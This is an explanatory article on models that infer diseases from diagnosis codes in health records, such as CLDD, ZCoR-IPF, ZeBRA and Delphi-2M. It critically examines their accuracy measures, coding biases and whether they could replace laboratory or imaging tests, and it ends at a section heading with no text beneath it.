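# Diagnosing disease from health records without tests: the evidence needed before a model can replace laboratory or imaging tests

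## Diagnosis codes, medical tests and measures of accuracy

Test-free disease detection uses a computer model to infer diseases from the health records that a hospital or clinic already holds, in patients who have not been tested for those diseases. The model learns from past patients which diagnoses tend to occur together and applies those patterns to a new patient's history. It outputs an inferred diagnosis, usually with a score. Doctors have always guessed at disease from a patient's history, but the newer proposal is to do this for hundreds or thousands of diseases at once and use the results in place of some laboratory and imaging tests.

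Zhao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Test-free Disease Detection Based on Big Data*, built a model called CLDD to detect or predict diseases from existing records "without the need of additional medical tests". Scanners and specialised laboratory tests need costly equipment and trained staff, patients with poor insurance may struggle to pay for them, and long work-ups lengthen the wait for everyone else. No hospital can test every patient for everything, so some diseases go unnoticed until they are advanced. A cheap search through existing data might catch a few of them earlier.

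In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, patients still have confirmatory tests, but only for the few diseases that the model ranks highest, such as the top three. The saving comes from not ordering tests for the diseases ranked lower.

### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is a hospital's or practice's digital file on a patient. The data behind CLDD come from MIMIC-IV, a public research database that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues compiled from the records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023). It covers about 180,000 patients and 431,000 hospital stays between 2008 and 2019. For each stay, it includes laboratory values, microbiology cultures, drug orders, discharge summaries, radiology reports and billing data.

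Diagnosis codes are recorded in the billing data. Each is a short string from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's catalogue. For example, I10 is the code for ordinary high blood pressure. Codes are much easier to use in a model than a doctor's notes because they come from a fixed list and need little cleaning.

### Who assigns the codes, and why

The ICD began in 1893 as a French physician's list of 179 causes of death. In October 1983, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, started paying for hospital stays according to groups built from ICD codes.

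*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes how a typical hospital stay is coded. A clerk records an admitting diagnosis. Doctors order tests, revise their opinion as results arrive and, at discharge, write a summary that lists the diagnoses in words. A coder in the medical records department, who is generally not the treating clinician, then reads the file and picks the codes. Software sorts the codes into a payment group, and the billing department sends the claim. The codes in MIMIC-IV were produced this way. According to *diagnoses_icd*, the documentation for MIMIC's diagnosis table, they are the diagnoses that the hospital billed at discharge, and trained staff chose them after reading signed clinical notes. One stay can have up to 39 codes.

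Errors can enter at each step. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of a stroke patient whom one doctor correctly describes as having an intracerebral haemorrhage (code 431) and another, also correctly, as having a cerebrovascular accident (code 436). Money influences coding too, since codes for serious accompanying illnesses can justify a higher tier of payment, as *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* (2024) explains. Practice also varies by setting. In four Tasmanian emergency departments, clinicians choose the codes themselves, and *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026) rated 66.8% of their choices accurate. Only 4.3% were plainly incorrect, so much of the problem was vagueness.

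Under the official American coding rules, a diagnosis code can be assigned without a confirming test. The current edition, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), published by the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), took effect on 1 October 2026. A clinician's statement that a patient has a condition is sufficient, and the coder does not apply clinical criteria to it. If a hospital doctor writes "probable pneumonia" in the discharge diagnosis, the coder enters pneumonia as if it were confirmed. If a doctor in an outpatient clinic writes the same words, the coder must code the symptoms instead, such as cough or fever. Abnormal laboratory results from a hospital stay are not coded unless the clinician indicates that they matter. Unlike pneumonia, HIV can be coded only when confirmed, but the clinician's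 statement counts as confirmation and no positive blood test is required.

Coding rules serve billing and statistics reasonably well. But a model trained on diagnosis codes learns from what clinicians wrote down and coders thought reportable.

### What a missing code can mean

The absence of a code is harder to interpret than its presence. A patient with no diabetes code may not have diabetes, may never have been checked for it, or may have been diagnosed and treated at another clinic.

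Coded data almost never record that someone looked for a disease and did not find it, so a missing code does not show whether anyone looked. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, calls this "hidden missingness". He distinguishes a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which rests on very little. The amount of information varies widely between patients. In his study of 79,354 people with type 2 diabetes in one health system, the number of contacts available to establish a patient's medical history ranged from 2 to 1,437.

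Health records have large gaps when patients also receive care elsewhere. Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, compared the records of two Massachusetts hospital networks with Medicare insurance claims, which cover care from any provider. The patients were 65 or older and had heart or circulatory conditions or related risk factors. For the four-fifths of patients whose care seemed most scattered, the hospital records contained only 21% to 28% of the heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds. For the remaining fifth, whose care was most concentrated in one network, the records contained 55% to 66%.

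The gap can be wider for chronic disease. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* (2022) examined people in Taiwan with a prescription for diabetes pills. In the six months before their first recorded prescription, 3% had a type 2 diabetes diagnosis in the hospital's own database, compared with 68% in the linked insurance claims.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*. They compared records with insurance claims on 42 conditions and medicines, and found acceptable agreement once a record captured roughly 30% of a patient's encounters. However, they judged agreement by whether groups of patients looked similar enough for research, which is a much looser standard than knowing whether a particular person has a disease.

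A diagnosis code may also be missing because the doctor made the diagnosis but typed it as free text. In 84 general practices in Victoria, Australia, 26.4% of diagnoses of six common or important chronic diseases had no code, according to *Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* (2024). *What does validation of cases in electronic record databases mean?* (2011) cites an estimate that only half of HIV-positive patients have the diagnosis coded in their primary care record, and suggests that doctors may deliberately record stigmatising conditions only as text to keep them out of summaries.

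Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a blank in their data may belong to a patient who never had the relevant test, and then assume that most blanks mean no disease. For an uncommon disease, this assumption will be right for nearly all patients, but it will be wrong for the undiagnosed patients the model is supposed to find.

### What a test adds

A test produces a new observation. A record may show that a man is 58, overweight and taking blood pressure tablets, all of which make diabetes more likely. A haemoglobin A1c blood test, which reflects his average blood sugar over the past two or three months, gives direct evidence of whether he has it. Tests often show how severe a disease is as well, and a scan can show where it is. A doctor needs this information before treating the disease.

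A negative test result is as useful as a positive one because it turns weak evidence against a disease into strong evidence. Inference from old records can make a disease seem less likely, but it cannot provide the same evidence because nobody has checked the patient for the disease.

Tests can be wrong too, and some conditions have no good test. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, which no blood test or scan could confirm when they wrote. Clinicians who assessed the same patients agreed on that diagnosis only 57% of the time. So for each disease, researchers have to choose a reference test, the examination they accept as showing whether the disease is present, and judge the model against it.

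The term "test-free" can be misleading. Such a model requires no new tests, but it still depends on earlier ones, because many of the diagnosis codes it uses were recorded as a result of a test.

### Predicting a code, detecting a disease, ruling it out

Papers in this field shift between three questions: whether a patient's record will later gain a diabetes code, whether the patient has diabetes today, and whether the patient can safely go without the blood test.

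Researchers can test how well a model predicts future codes using existing records alone. They hide the later part of each record, have the model rank the diseases, and count how many of the hidden codes it placed near the top. Zhao and colleagues tested CLDD this way, training it on the earliest 80% of each patient's codes and holding back the last 20%. Their title uses the word "detection", but a later code may reflect a disease that began after the prediction, or an older one that doctors had not noticed before. It may also not reflect a disease, since the 2,000 "diseases" in their data include do-not-resuscitate status and long-term use of aspirin.

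The dates of diagnosis codes are also unreliable. British general practitioners may first code the symptoms or the referral, and the diagnosis code may appear only when a specialised drug is prescribed. *Optimising Use of Electronic Health Records* (2013), a study of rheumatoid arthritis, therefore warns that the date of a code may bear little relation to the date of diagnosis. If no doctor ever finds a patient's disease, it is never coded, and a model that correctly ranks it first is marked wrong.

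To show that a model detects disease present now, researchers need to give the reference test to patients with high and low scores alike, at about the time of the prediction. To show that it can rule disease out, they need to know how many of the low-scoring patients it would leave untested have the disease, which means testing those patients at least once, in a study. Zhao and colleagues' plan to test only for the top three diseases would in effect rule out the other 1,997, although most patients would never have been tested for most of those anyway.

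### A worked example with 10,000 patients

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a perfect reference test would find them all. A model scores every patient and flags the 1,000 whose scores are above a chosen cut-off. Of these, 120 have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,920 | 9,000 |
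| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags (120 of 200, or 60%). Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag (8,920 of 9,800, or 91%). Both measures group people by whether they have the disease, which a doctor in the clinic doesn't know.

The doctor knows only whether the model flagged the patient, and so needs the table read the other way. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 120 of 1,000, or 12%. The miss rate is the share of unflagged patients who have it, here 80 of 9,000, or 0.89%. (Medical papers more often report the negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the miss rate.)

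The model is fairly useful for finding disease. Testing all 10,000 patients takes 50 tests for each case found, while testing only the flagged patients takes about eight. It is much less useful for ruling disease out. A hospital that tested nobody would miss disease in 2% of its patients. The model lowers that risk to 0.89% for unflagged patients, but 80 of the 200 sick patients still go untested. Overall accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is not useful here because the model scores 90.4%, while a model that flagged nobody would score 98%.

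The miss rate also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. In a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would miss 800 of them. Those 800 would be among about 8,080 unflagged patients, a miss rate of 9.9%.

Many papers emphasize the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The example has 200 × 9,800, or 1.96 million, such pairs, and the AUC is the share that the model ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling everyone's predicted risk would leave it unchanged but badly worsen the model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk.

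An AUC also depends on who counts as having the disease. For patients with scattered care, Kar and colleagues' model for heart attack and stroke had an AUC of 0.750 when they counted only events in the hospital's own records. The AUC fell to 0.659 when they added events from insurance claims.

An AUC is not enough to decide whether a patient can skip a test, even if it was measured against a flawless reference test. It summarises how well the model ranks patients over every possible cut-off, and it does not depend on how common the disease is. The model in the example would have the same AUC in the general hospital, where it misses disease in 0.89% of unflagged patients, as in the specialist clinic, where it misses disease in 9.9%. To make the decision, a hospital needs the miss rate at the cut-off it will use, among the patients who would go without the test.

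## How models infer diseases from diagnosis codes

CLDD infers a patient's diseases from the records of patients with similar diagnosis codes. It borrows this method from online shops, which predict what a customer will buy next from what customers with similar purchases bought. Other groups have built different kinds of models. ZCoR-IPF and its successor ZeBRA search a patient's past codes for signs of one particular disease. A growing number of models, built like the language models behind chatbots, predict the next entry in a person's medical history.

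### CLDD: recommending diseases as a shop recommends products

Zhao and colleagues used the 61,191 patients in MIMIC-IV who had at least two hospital admissions and had prescriptions, diagnoses and procedures on file. They kept only the 2,000 most common codes and built a matrix, Y, with one row per patient and one column per code. A cell contains 1 if the patient ever received the code and 0 if not. Only 1.093% of the 122 million cells contain a 1, or about 22 codes per patient.

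American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, partway through the period MIMIC-IV covers. The columns include codes from both editions, so one illness can occupy two columns. Zhao and colleagues print a ranked list for one patient in which acute on chronic systolic heart failure appears second under its old code and fourth under its new one. If a coder re-entered a long-known illness after the switch, it could count as a newly predicted disease.

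The matrix also describes a network in which a line links each patient to each of their codes. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who has diseases 1 and 3. A second patient has disease 3 and disease 2, so a path runs from the first patient through disease 3 and the second patient to disease 2. That path is weak evidence that the first patient might have disease 2. Two separate paths lead to disease 4, so the first patient is more likely to have disease 4 than disease 2.

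To turn this idea into arithmetic, CLDD represents each code d by a list of k numbers, $z_d$, which training adjusts. Each patient p has a list of the same length, in two parts:

$$z_p = [\,z_{p^+};\; z_{p^-}\,]$$

Training adjusts the first part. The second part is fixed and encodes the patient's age band, sex and race. The study selected patients partly by their prescriptions and procedures, but the patient's list does not encode these.

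Each code then passes a "message" to every patient who has it:

$$I_{p \leftarrow d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_p|\,|N_d|}}\; W\,(z_d \circ z_p)$$

Here $|N_p|$ is the number of codes the patient has and $|N_d|$ is the number of patients with the code. ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and W is a grid of weights that training adjusts. The fraction at the front makes common codes count for less. For a patient with 25 codes, it is 1/√(25 × 10,000), or 1/500, for a code that 10,000 patients share, and 1/50 for a code that only 100 share. This is sensible, since knowing that two patients both have high blood pressure reveals little about what else they have in common.

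The model adds up the messages to update the patient's list:

$$z_p^{(1)} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\Big(\sum_{d \in N_p} I_{p \leftarrow d}\Big)$$

The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The model updates each code's list from the patients who have that code, just as it updates each patient's list from the patient's codes. After one round, a patient's list reflects the patient's own codes. Further rounds add information from other patients who share those codes, and then from those patients' other codes.

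The full model does all of this at once for the whole network. It puts Y into a larger matrix A that covers patients and codes together, and rescales it by the number of links each one has, which the diagonal matrix D contains:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & Y \\ Y^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = D^{-1/2}(A + I)\,D^{-1/2}$$

Adding the identity matrix I lets each patient and code keep some of its own information. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ once moves information one step along the network, and multiplying i times moves it i steps. Each layer l of the model blends the distances from 1 to K:

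$$S^{(l)} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta_i^{(l)} \hat{A}^{\,i}\Big) Z^{(l-1)}, \qquad \beta_i^{(l)} \propto e^{\alpha_i^{(l)}}$$

Z is the table of all the patients' and codes' lists. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model scales each layer's weights β so that they sum to 1, and training sets them through the α values. The layer then combines the blended information with the lists it started from:

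$$G^{(l)} = S^{(l)}W_{gc}^{(l)} + \mathbf{1}(b_{gc}^{(l)})^{\top}, \qquad B^{(l)} = (Z^{(l-1)} \circ S^{(l)})\,W_{bi}^{(l)}$$

$$Z^{(l)} = \mathrm{RowNorm}\big(\mathrm{Dropout}(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(G^{(l)} + B^{(l)}))\big)$$

The W and b terms are further weights for training to adjust. Dropout blanks out some numbers at random during training, which discourages memorising, and RowNorm scales every list to the same length. Finally, CLDD joins the lists from all layers end to end and computes a score for each patient and code by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

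$$Z = Z^{(0)} \,\|\, Z^{(1)} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, Z^{(L)}, \qquad \hat{x}_{pd} = z_p^{\top} z_d$$

Sorting a patient's 2,000 scores, and dropping the codes already on file, produces the ranked list.

### How CLDD treats a missing code

Training consists of repeated comparisons. The program takes a patient, a code $d_1$ that the patient has and a code $d_2$ that the patient does not have, and adjusts the weights so that the first scores higher than the second. The quantity it tries to make small is

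$$L = \sum_{(p,\,d_1,\,d_2)} -\ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{pd_1} - \hat{x}_{pd_2}) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the last term discourages large weights. If the recorded code scores 2 points above the unrecorded one, the comparison adds 0.13 to the total. If it scores 2 points below, it adds 2.13.

These comparisons rely on the assumption that a blank usually means no disease. If a man has undiagnosed diabetes, every comparison that draws diabetes as his $d_2$ lowers his diabetes score. The method can tolerate a few wrong blanks because the codes of similar patients raise the score again. But in a group that rarely gets tested, few patients have codes that can raise the scores of the others.

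CLDD's scores are not probabilities, because only the differences between one patient's scores matter. Adding 5 to all of a patient's scores would not change the comparisons above. A doctor can therefore see which disease CLDD ranks first but not whether the patient's risk of that disease is 2% or 40%, and the decision to skip a test depends on that risk.

The model also has parameters specific to each patient, learned from that patient's codes during training, so a new patient has no such parameters until someone fits them.

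### What CLDD recovered

Zhao and colleagues hid the last fifth of each patient's codes, about four per patient, and had CLDD suggest 20. Hospitals assign all the codes for a stay at once, so the split between known and hidden codes can fall within a single stay. Researchers usually set aside a third portion of the data for choosing settings, such as the number of layers, so that they don't use the test data until the end, but Zhao and colleagues did not. If test scores guided any of those choices, the published figures are somewhat inflated.

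They compared CLDD with five existing recommender methods. The closest rivals were NGCF and LightGCN, which also pass information around a network.

| Measure | Meaning | Best rival | CLDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Average share of a patient's hidden codes that appear in the 20 suggestions | 0.0743 | 0.0790 |
| Precision | Share of the 20 suggestions that match a hidden code | 0.0118 | 0.0127 |
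| Hit rate | Share of patients with at least one match | 0.1977 | 0.2128 |
| NDCG | Like recall, but with more credit for matches near the top | 0.0393 | 0.0420 |
| AUC | Chance that a hidden code ranks above a code the patient never received | 0.7029 | 0.7235 |

CLDD recovered about 8% of an average patient's hidden codes, and for about 79% of patients none of its 20 suggestions matched. The 6.33% improvement in recall reported in the abstract is a relative gain, from 7.43% to 7.90%. The gain in precision over the best competing method amounts to about one more correct suggestion for every 56 patients.

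Even a perfect model would have low precision on this task, because it makes 20 suggestions when only about four codes are hidden, so average precision cannot exceed about 22%. CLDD's precision was 1.27%, roughly 6% of that maximum. This was still much better than the 0.2% or so expected from picking 20 codes at random from those not on the patient's file.

A more demanding test would compare CLDD with a fixed list of the most common codes, the same for every patient except that it leaves out codes already in their record. Such a list could do well, since high blood pressure is a decent guess for most older hospital patients. None of the five methods compared with CLDD is a list of this kind, so the results do not show how much CLDD gains from using each patient's record.

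The AUC raises the same doubt. Zhao and colleagues calculated it separately for each patient, comparing the patient's hidden codes with codes the patient never received, and then averaged the results. The AUC in the worked example of 10,000 patients instead compares people with and without one disease. Ranking codes by frequency, in the same order for every patient, would score above 0.5 on the per-patient version because common codes are more often among the hidden ones. It would score exactly 0.5 on the ordinary version for every disease, since all patients would get the same score. CLDD's AUC of 0.7235 therefore does not show that the model can identify which patients have diabetes.

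A hospital that acted on every suggestion would investigate about 79 for each one that matched a hidden code. Some of the other 78 could be real diseases that no doctor had found. Zhao and colleagues propose confirmatory tests for only the top few suggestions, but their accuracy figures are for lists of 20.

The paper's case studies look far better than its averages. They show nine patients whom Zhao and colleagues picked because CLDD had its highest precision or recall on them. For one, the top two suggestions were cirrhosis of the liver and the swollen veins in the gullet that cirrhosis causes. For another, who had diabetic nerve damage, CLDD suggested a bone infection in the foot and an amputated toe, both of which were among the hidden codes. However, a missing toe can be seen without a test. Other suggestions include do-not-resuscitate status, a previous bypass operation and headache.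 These are fair predictions of what a coder will write next, but they would not replace any scans.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the case studies show "strong interpretability and clinical reliability", but later concede that CLDD's interpretability for individual patients "remains limited". They also compare pairs of diseases. Coronary artery disease and high blood fats have a co-occurrence rate of 42.97% in the data, but their lists of numbers in CLDD are barely correlated (0.08). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the model discounting diagnoses that doctors merely tend to code together. Lung cancer and a flare-up of chronic bronchitis have a co-occurrence rate of only 6.2% but a higher correlation (0.35), which they interpret as the model finding a hidden link. Both interpretations are plausible, but if high and low correlations both count as successes, the analysis could not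 have counted against the model.

### ZCoR-IPF: one disease, read from weekly patterns

A model that screens for a single disease can learn from that disease's typical history. ZCoR-IPF, published in 2022, screens for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Before drugs that slow it became available in 2014, patients typically lived two to five years after diagnosis. Its early signs are breathlessness and a mild cough, which patients put down to age and doctors often attribute to more common heart and lung conditions. Diagnosis usually takes a high-resolution CT scan, often at an expert centre. ZCoR-IPF is meant to send more people for that scan and to send them sooner.

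Its developers trained it on American insurance claims. For people who received an IPF code, they gave the model two years of codes ending one year before that code. The comparison group was people who received no IPF code in the two years after the point of screening. The full study, including the test data, covered 2,983,215 people, of whom 54,247 had an IPF diagnosis.

The method has four steps.

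1. Sort all diagnosis codes into 51 broad categories, such as infections or hormonal disorders.
2. For each category, write the patient's history as a string with one symbol per week: 1 if the patient received a code from that category, 2 if the patient received only codes from other categories, and 0 if there were none. Every patient then has 51 strings.
3. For each category, fit small statistical machines called probabilistic finite automata to the strings. An automaton has a few internal states. Each state gives the probabilities of the next symbol, and the symbol that appears determines the next state. The developers fitted separate automata for men and women and for people with and without a later IPF diagnosis, which makes 51 × 2 × 2 = 204.
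4. For a new patient, calculate how probable each string is under the automaton for future IPF patients and under the one for everyone else. The developers call the difference the sequence likelihood defect.

The timing of codes matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that future IPF patients have a 10% chance of another respiratory code in the week after one, and other people have a 5% chance. Each time a patient has respiratory codes in two consecutive weeks, the likelihood ratio of the IPF automaton to the other doubles. A count of respiratory codes over two years would miss this because it ignores how far apart they are.

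A conventional machine-learning model combines these differences and other measurements from the record, 667 features per patient in total, into one score. Past respiratory disorders contributed most to it, and metabolic, circulatory and eye diseases also ranked high.

The AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 on insurance records that the developers had held back, and 0.88 to 0.94 on University of Chicago records, where the estimates were much less certain. The developers also sent the finished program to staff at the Mayo Clinic, who ran it on the records of 861,280 people from a separate claims database and sent back only the results. The AUC there was 0.86. This is a good arrangement because the developers could not tune the program to data they never handled. A simpler model based on 87 suspected risk factors did clearly worse, and the neural networks they tried either performed poorly or performed inconsistently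 across databases.

At 95% specificity, ZCoR-IPF flagged 52% of the men and 60% of the women in the held-back claims who were later diagnosed with IPF. That is good for a search through old billing data and could bring forward many diagnoses, but it is a much weaker reason to skip a scan. The developers write that the model is less effective at ruling IPF out. At the stricter cut-offs they favour, an unflagged person's odds of a later diagnosis are still up to 70% of what they were before screening. They also calculated the share of flagged people who would have the disease by assuming that 5% of everyone screened had IPF, whereas 315 of the 861,280 people in the Mayo Clinic's sample, or about 0.04%, had a diagnosis.

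### ZeBRA: the same approach for dementia

Ishanu Chattopadhyay's laboratory at the University of Kentucky has since extended this kind of screening to other conditions. His university staff page lists dementia, lung fibrosis, autism, heart and metabolic disease, and suicide risk. The preprint *Bloodwork-free Early Screening for Alzheimer's Disease via Comorbid Pattern Recognition* reports results for the dementia version, ZeBRA (Zero-burden Risk Assessment). The training data, again from American insurance claims, covered 487,989 people with dementia and 12,483,718 without.

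ZeBRA uses prescriptions and procedures as well as diagnosis codes. Its developers split the training data in two. They used the first part to choose about 48,000 codes to track, including shortened codes that each cover a group of related ones. They also used it to calculate each code's odds ratio, which measures how much more common the code is among people who later have dementia. If 4% of future dementia patients and 2% of others have a certain code, its odds ratio is about 2. For each patient in the second part, ZeBRA summarised the odds ratios of the codes in their history, using measures such as the average, maximum and spread. Several base models made predictions from these summaries and from which codes were present, and a final model combined the predictions.

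ZeBRA predicted dementia diagnoses with an AUC of 0.93 one year ahead and 0.83 ten years ahead, in insurance records that its developers had held back from training. It did less well in two independent groups, patients in Chicago and volunteers in All of Us, a large American research programme. The table gives the AUC, followed by the sensitivity at a cut-off with 95% specificity.

| Time before diagnosis | Held-back insurance claims | Chicago | All of Us |
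|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.93, 69% | 0.87, 47% | 0.86, 42% |
| 5 years | 0.90, 52% | 0.84, 36% | 0.81, 34% |
| 10 years | 0.83, 33% | 0.82, 31% | 0.74, 26% |

One year ahead, ZeBRA flagged about seven in ten future patients in data like those it was trained on, but fewer than half elsewhere. The drop looks smaller in the AUC column, where the value falls from 0.93 to 0.87. The preprint's abstract reports positive likelihood ratios above 10 at 95% specificity. This ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags, here 5%. It stays above 10 in the insurance data for predictions up to five years ahead, but one year ahead it is about 9 in Chicago and 8 in All of Us.

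In all these figures, a person counts as having dementia if their records contain a dementia code or other signs of a diagnosis, such as dementia drugs. The developers also ran a small pilot on living patients, which compared ZeBRA's scores with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking with a maximum of 30 points. Patients with higher risk scores did worse on the test, with a correlation of −0.78. This correlation is strong, and the pilot is a welcome step beyond billing data, but age probably explains some of the correlation, since older people tend to have both higher dementia risk and lower test scores. The correlation also doesn't show how many flagged people have dementia, or how many unflagged people do.

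Paraknowledge's *ZeBRA-ADRD* software (2026) requires the patient's sex, date of birth and lists of dated codes, with at least 52 weeks between the first and last diagnosis. People who rarely see a doctor may therefore get no score. The sample input includes a procedure code for a pelvic X-ray. ZeBRA does not use the X-ray's result, but it can use the fact that a doctor ordered one, so it too draws on earlier tests.

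In its technology listing *Zero-burden Risk Assessment (ZeBRA) Platform*, the University of Chicago's Polsky Center markets ZeBRA as a "front-end population screening and triage layer" for conditions whose confirmatory tests are costly, invasive or rarely ordered before symptoms progress. A clinic that used it this way would test more people, or at least different ones. CLDD's developers instead promise fewer tests, and for that purpose the patients the model doesn't flag matter most.

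### Delphi-2M: predicting the next medical event

Language models produce text by predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the words before it. They use a type of neural network called a transformer, which calculates how much weight to give each earlier item when it predicts the next one. A medical history is also a sequence, so researchers have trained transformers on diagnosis codes instead of words.

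*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project with about half a million volunteers. Each participant's history lists the first occurrence of each diagnosis and the person's age at the time. The diagnoses are recorded as broad ICD-10 codes, so all type 2 diabetes falls under E11. The model covers 1,256 diagnoses, plus death, and also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking as inputs. It has 2.2 million adjustable weights, far fewer than the models behind chatbots.

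Shmatko and colleagues made three main changes to GPT-2, an early language model. They replaced the position of a word in the text with the person's age, because the gap between two diagnoses may be a week or twenty years. They added a second output, the time until the next event, and prevented the model from using one diagnosis to predict another recorded at the same moment. They also inserted "no event" markers at random into each history, about one every five years, so that the sequence includes long healthy periods.

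For each disease the model outputs a rate per day, λ. Under the exponential waiting-time model that Shmatko and colleagues use, the rates determine both what is likely to happen next and when:

$$P(\text{next event is } i) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad P(\text{no event for } t \text{ days}) = \exp\Big(-t\sum_j \lambda_j\Big)$$

Suppose a woman's rates add up to 0.002 per day and her rate for diabetes is 0.0001. Her expected wait until the next event is 500 days, and there is a 5% chance that it will be diabetes. If her diabetes rate stayed constant, her risk of a diagnosis within a year would be about 3.6%. Unlike a CLDD score, this risk can be compared with the risk at which a test becomes worthwhile. In UK Biobank, the predicted rates closely matched the observed numbers of cases within five-year age bands.

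Delphi-2M can also simulate a person's future health by repeatedly drawing an event at random according to the predicted rates and adding it to the history. Shmatko and colleagues ran these simulations for more than 63,000 people, using their records up to age 60. In the first year, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. After 20 years, this fell below 14%. The simulations reproduced disease rates in large groups well, so they may be more useful for planning health services than for advising individuals.

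### Delphi-2M's accuracy in Britain and Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues tested their model on UK Biobank participants left out of training and found an average AUC of about 0.76 across diseases. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model could not score well merely by predicting more illness in older people. However, some diagnoses are easy to predict because they refine one that a doctor made a few weeks earlier. The average AUC fell to 0.70 when the model predicted ten years ahead.

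A later test on diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, starting a year after the model's data ended, gave an average AUC of 0.69. Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, without retraining, to registry records of 1.93 million Danes. The average AUC was 0.67, although the Danish registers had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. The fair comparison is with 0.69, so moving to another country reduced accuracy only slightly. Diseases that were easy to predict in Britain also tended to be easy to predict in Denmark. Still, 0.67 is not high. If we pair a person who later developed an average disease with a comparable person who did not, the model gave the first person the lower score in about a third of pairs.

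Delphi-2M learned patterns in record-keeping as well as in disease. UK Biobank combines hospital, general practice, cancer and death records with participants' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. For diseases found only in hospital records, predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital record. Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker. But people whose hospital records are missing from the data also get low predicted rates, mostly because of the missing records. The volunteers are also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the British population. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before that, and Shmatko and colleagues warn that the model is unreliable above 80.

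### Newer transformers

Some work in 2026 has aimed to make such models easier to use. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes a version of Delphi-2M that runs in an ordinary web browser, so a patient's history never leaves the user's computer. This removes a privacy problem but does not affect accuracy.

Other groups have changed what the model learns to predict. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a transformer called ORA on events and their timing, and compared it with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. On records from a second American hospital system, ORA was far better at predicting death (AUC 0.968 against 0.875) and long hospital stays (0.866 against 0.773). Among diseases, it did better on fatty liver disease (0.745 against 0.681) and coeliac disease (0.749 against 0.650, with an uncertainty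 of 0.03 to 0.04 on each figure), slightly better on heart attack (0.850 against 0.833), and no better on stroke (0.870 against 0.872). Papers often report AUCs for death or length of stay next to the disease results, but a good AUC for either does not show how well a model finds a particular disease.

Using such a model in another country can require converting that country's records. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (October 2026) describes models trained on Taiwan's national insurance records and then tested on American ones, including MIMIC-IV. The researchers had to map the entries in one of the American datasets onto the Taiwanese vocabulary before the models could use them. In the disease tests, the models predicted whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart attack, pancreatic cancer, lupus, high blood fats or high blood pressure within a year. Like Delphi-2M, these models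 predict later diagnoses rather than detect present disease.

### Codes against a blood test

Few of these studies compare a model with a test it might replace. Shmatko and colleagues did so for diabetes and found that haemoglobin A1c alone predicted diagnoses better than Delphi-2M did from a person's whole medical history, both for the next event and for periods of up to two years. The comparison somewhat favours the blood test, because doctors use it to diagnose diabetes, but it is still the relevant one for a clinic deciding whether to replace the test with a model.

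Delphi-2M was about as accurate as the risk scores that doctors already use for heart disease and dementia. It also generally outperformed MILTON, a machine-learning model that uses 67 biological measurements, across about 400 diagnoses. For diabetes and many other conditions, though, Shmatko and colleagues call such measurements "indispensable". They suggest that models like Delphi-2M could identify the people who would benefit most from a diagnostic test, and could be "useful additions to currently used diagnostic pipelines, rather than replacements".

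They also propose adding blood tests to the inputs, and other researchers have taken a similar approach. HealthFormer, the transformer in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), learns from measurements of the body, including blood tests. The researchers applied it without changes to people in other studies and reported its accuracy as a correlation, where 1 is perfect. The median correlation was 0.52 across the 74 measurements shared with UK Biobank and 0.39 across the 37 shared with a US national health survey. HealthFormer may well be more useful than a model limited to codes, but it depends on the kind of tests that CLDD's developers hope to avoid.

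## Deciding which test the model would replace and what risk of a miss is acceptable

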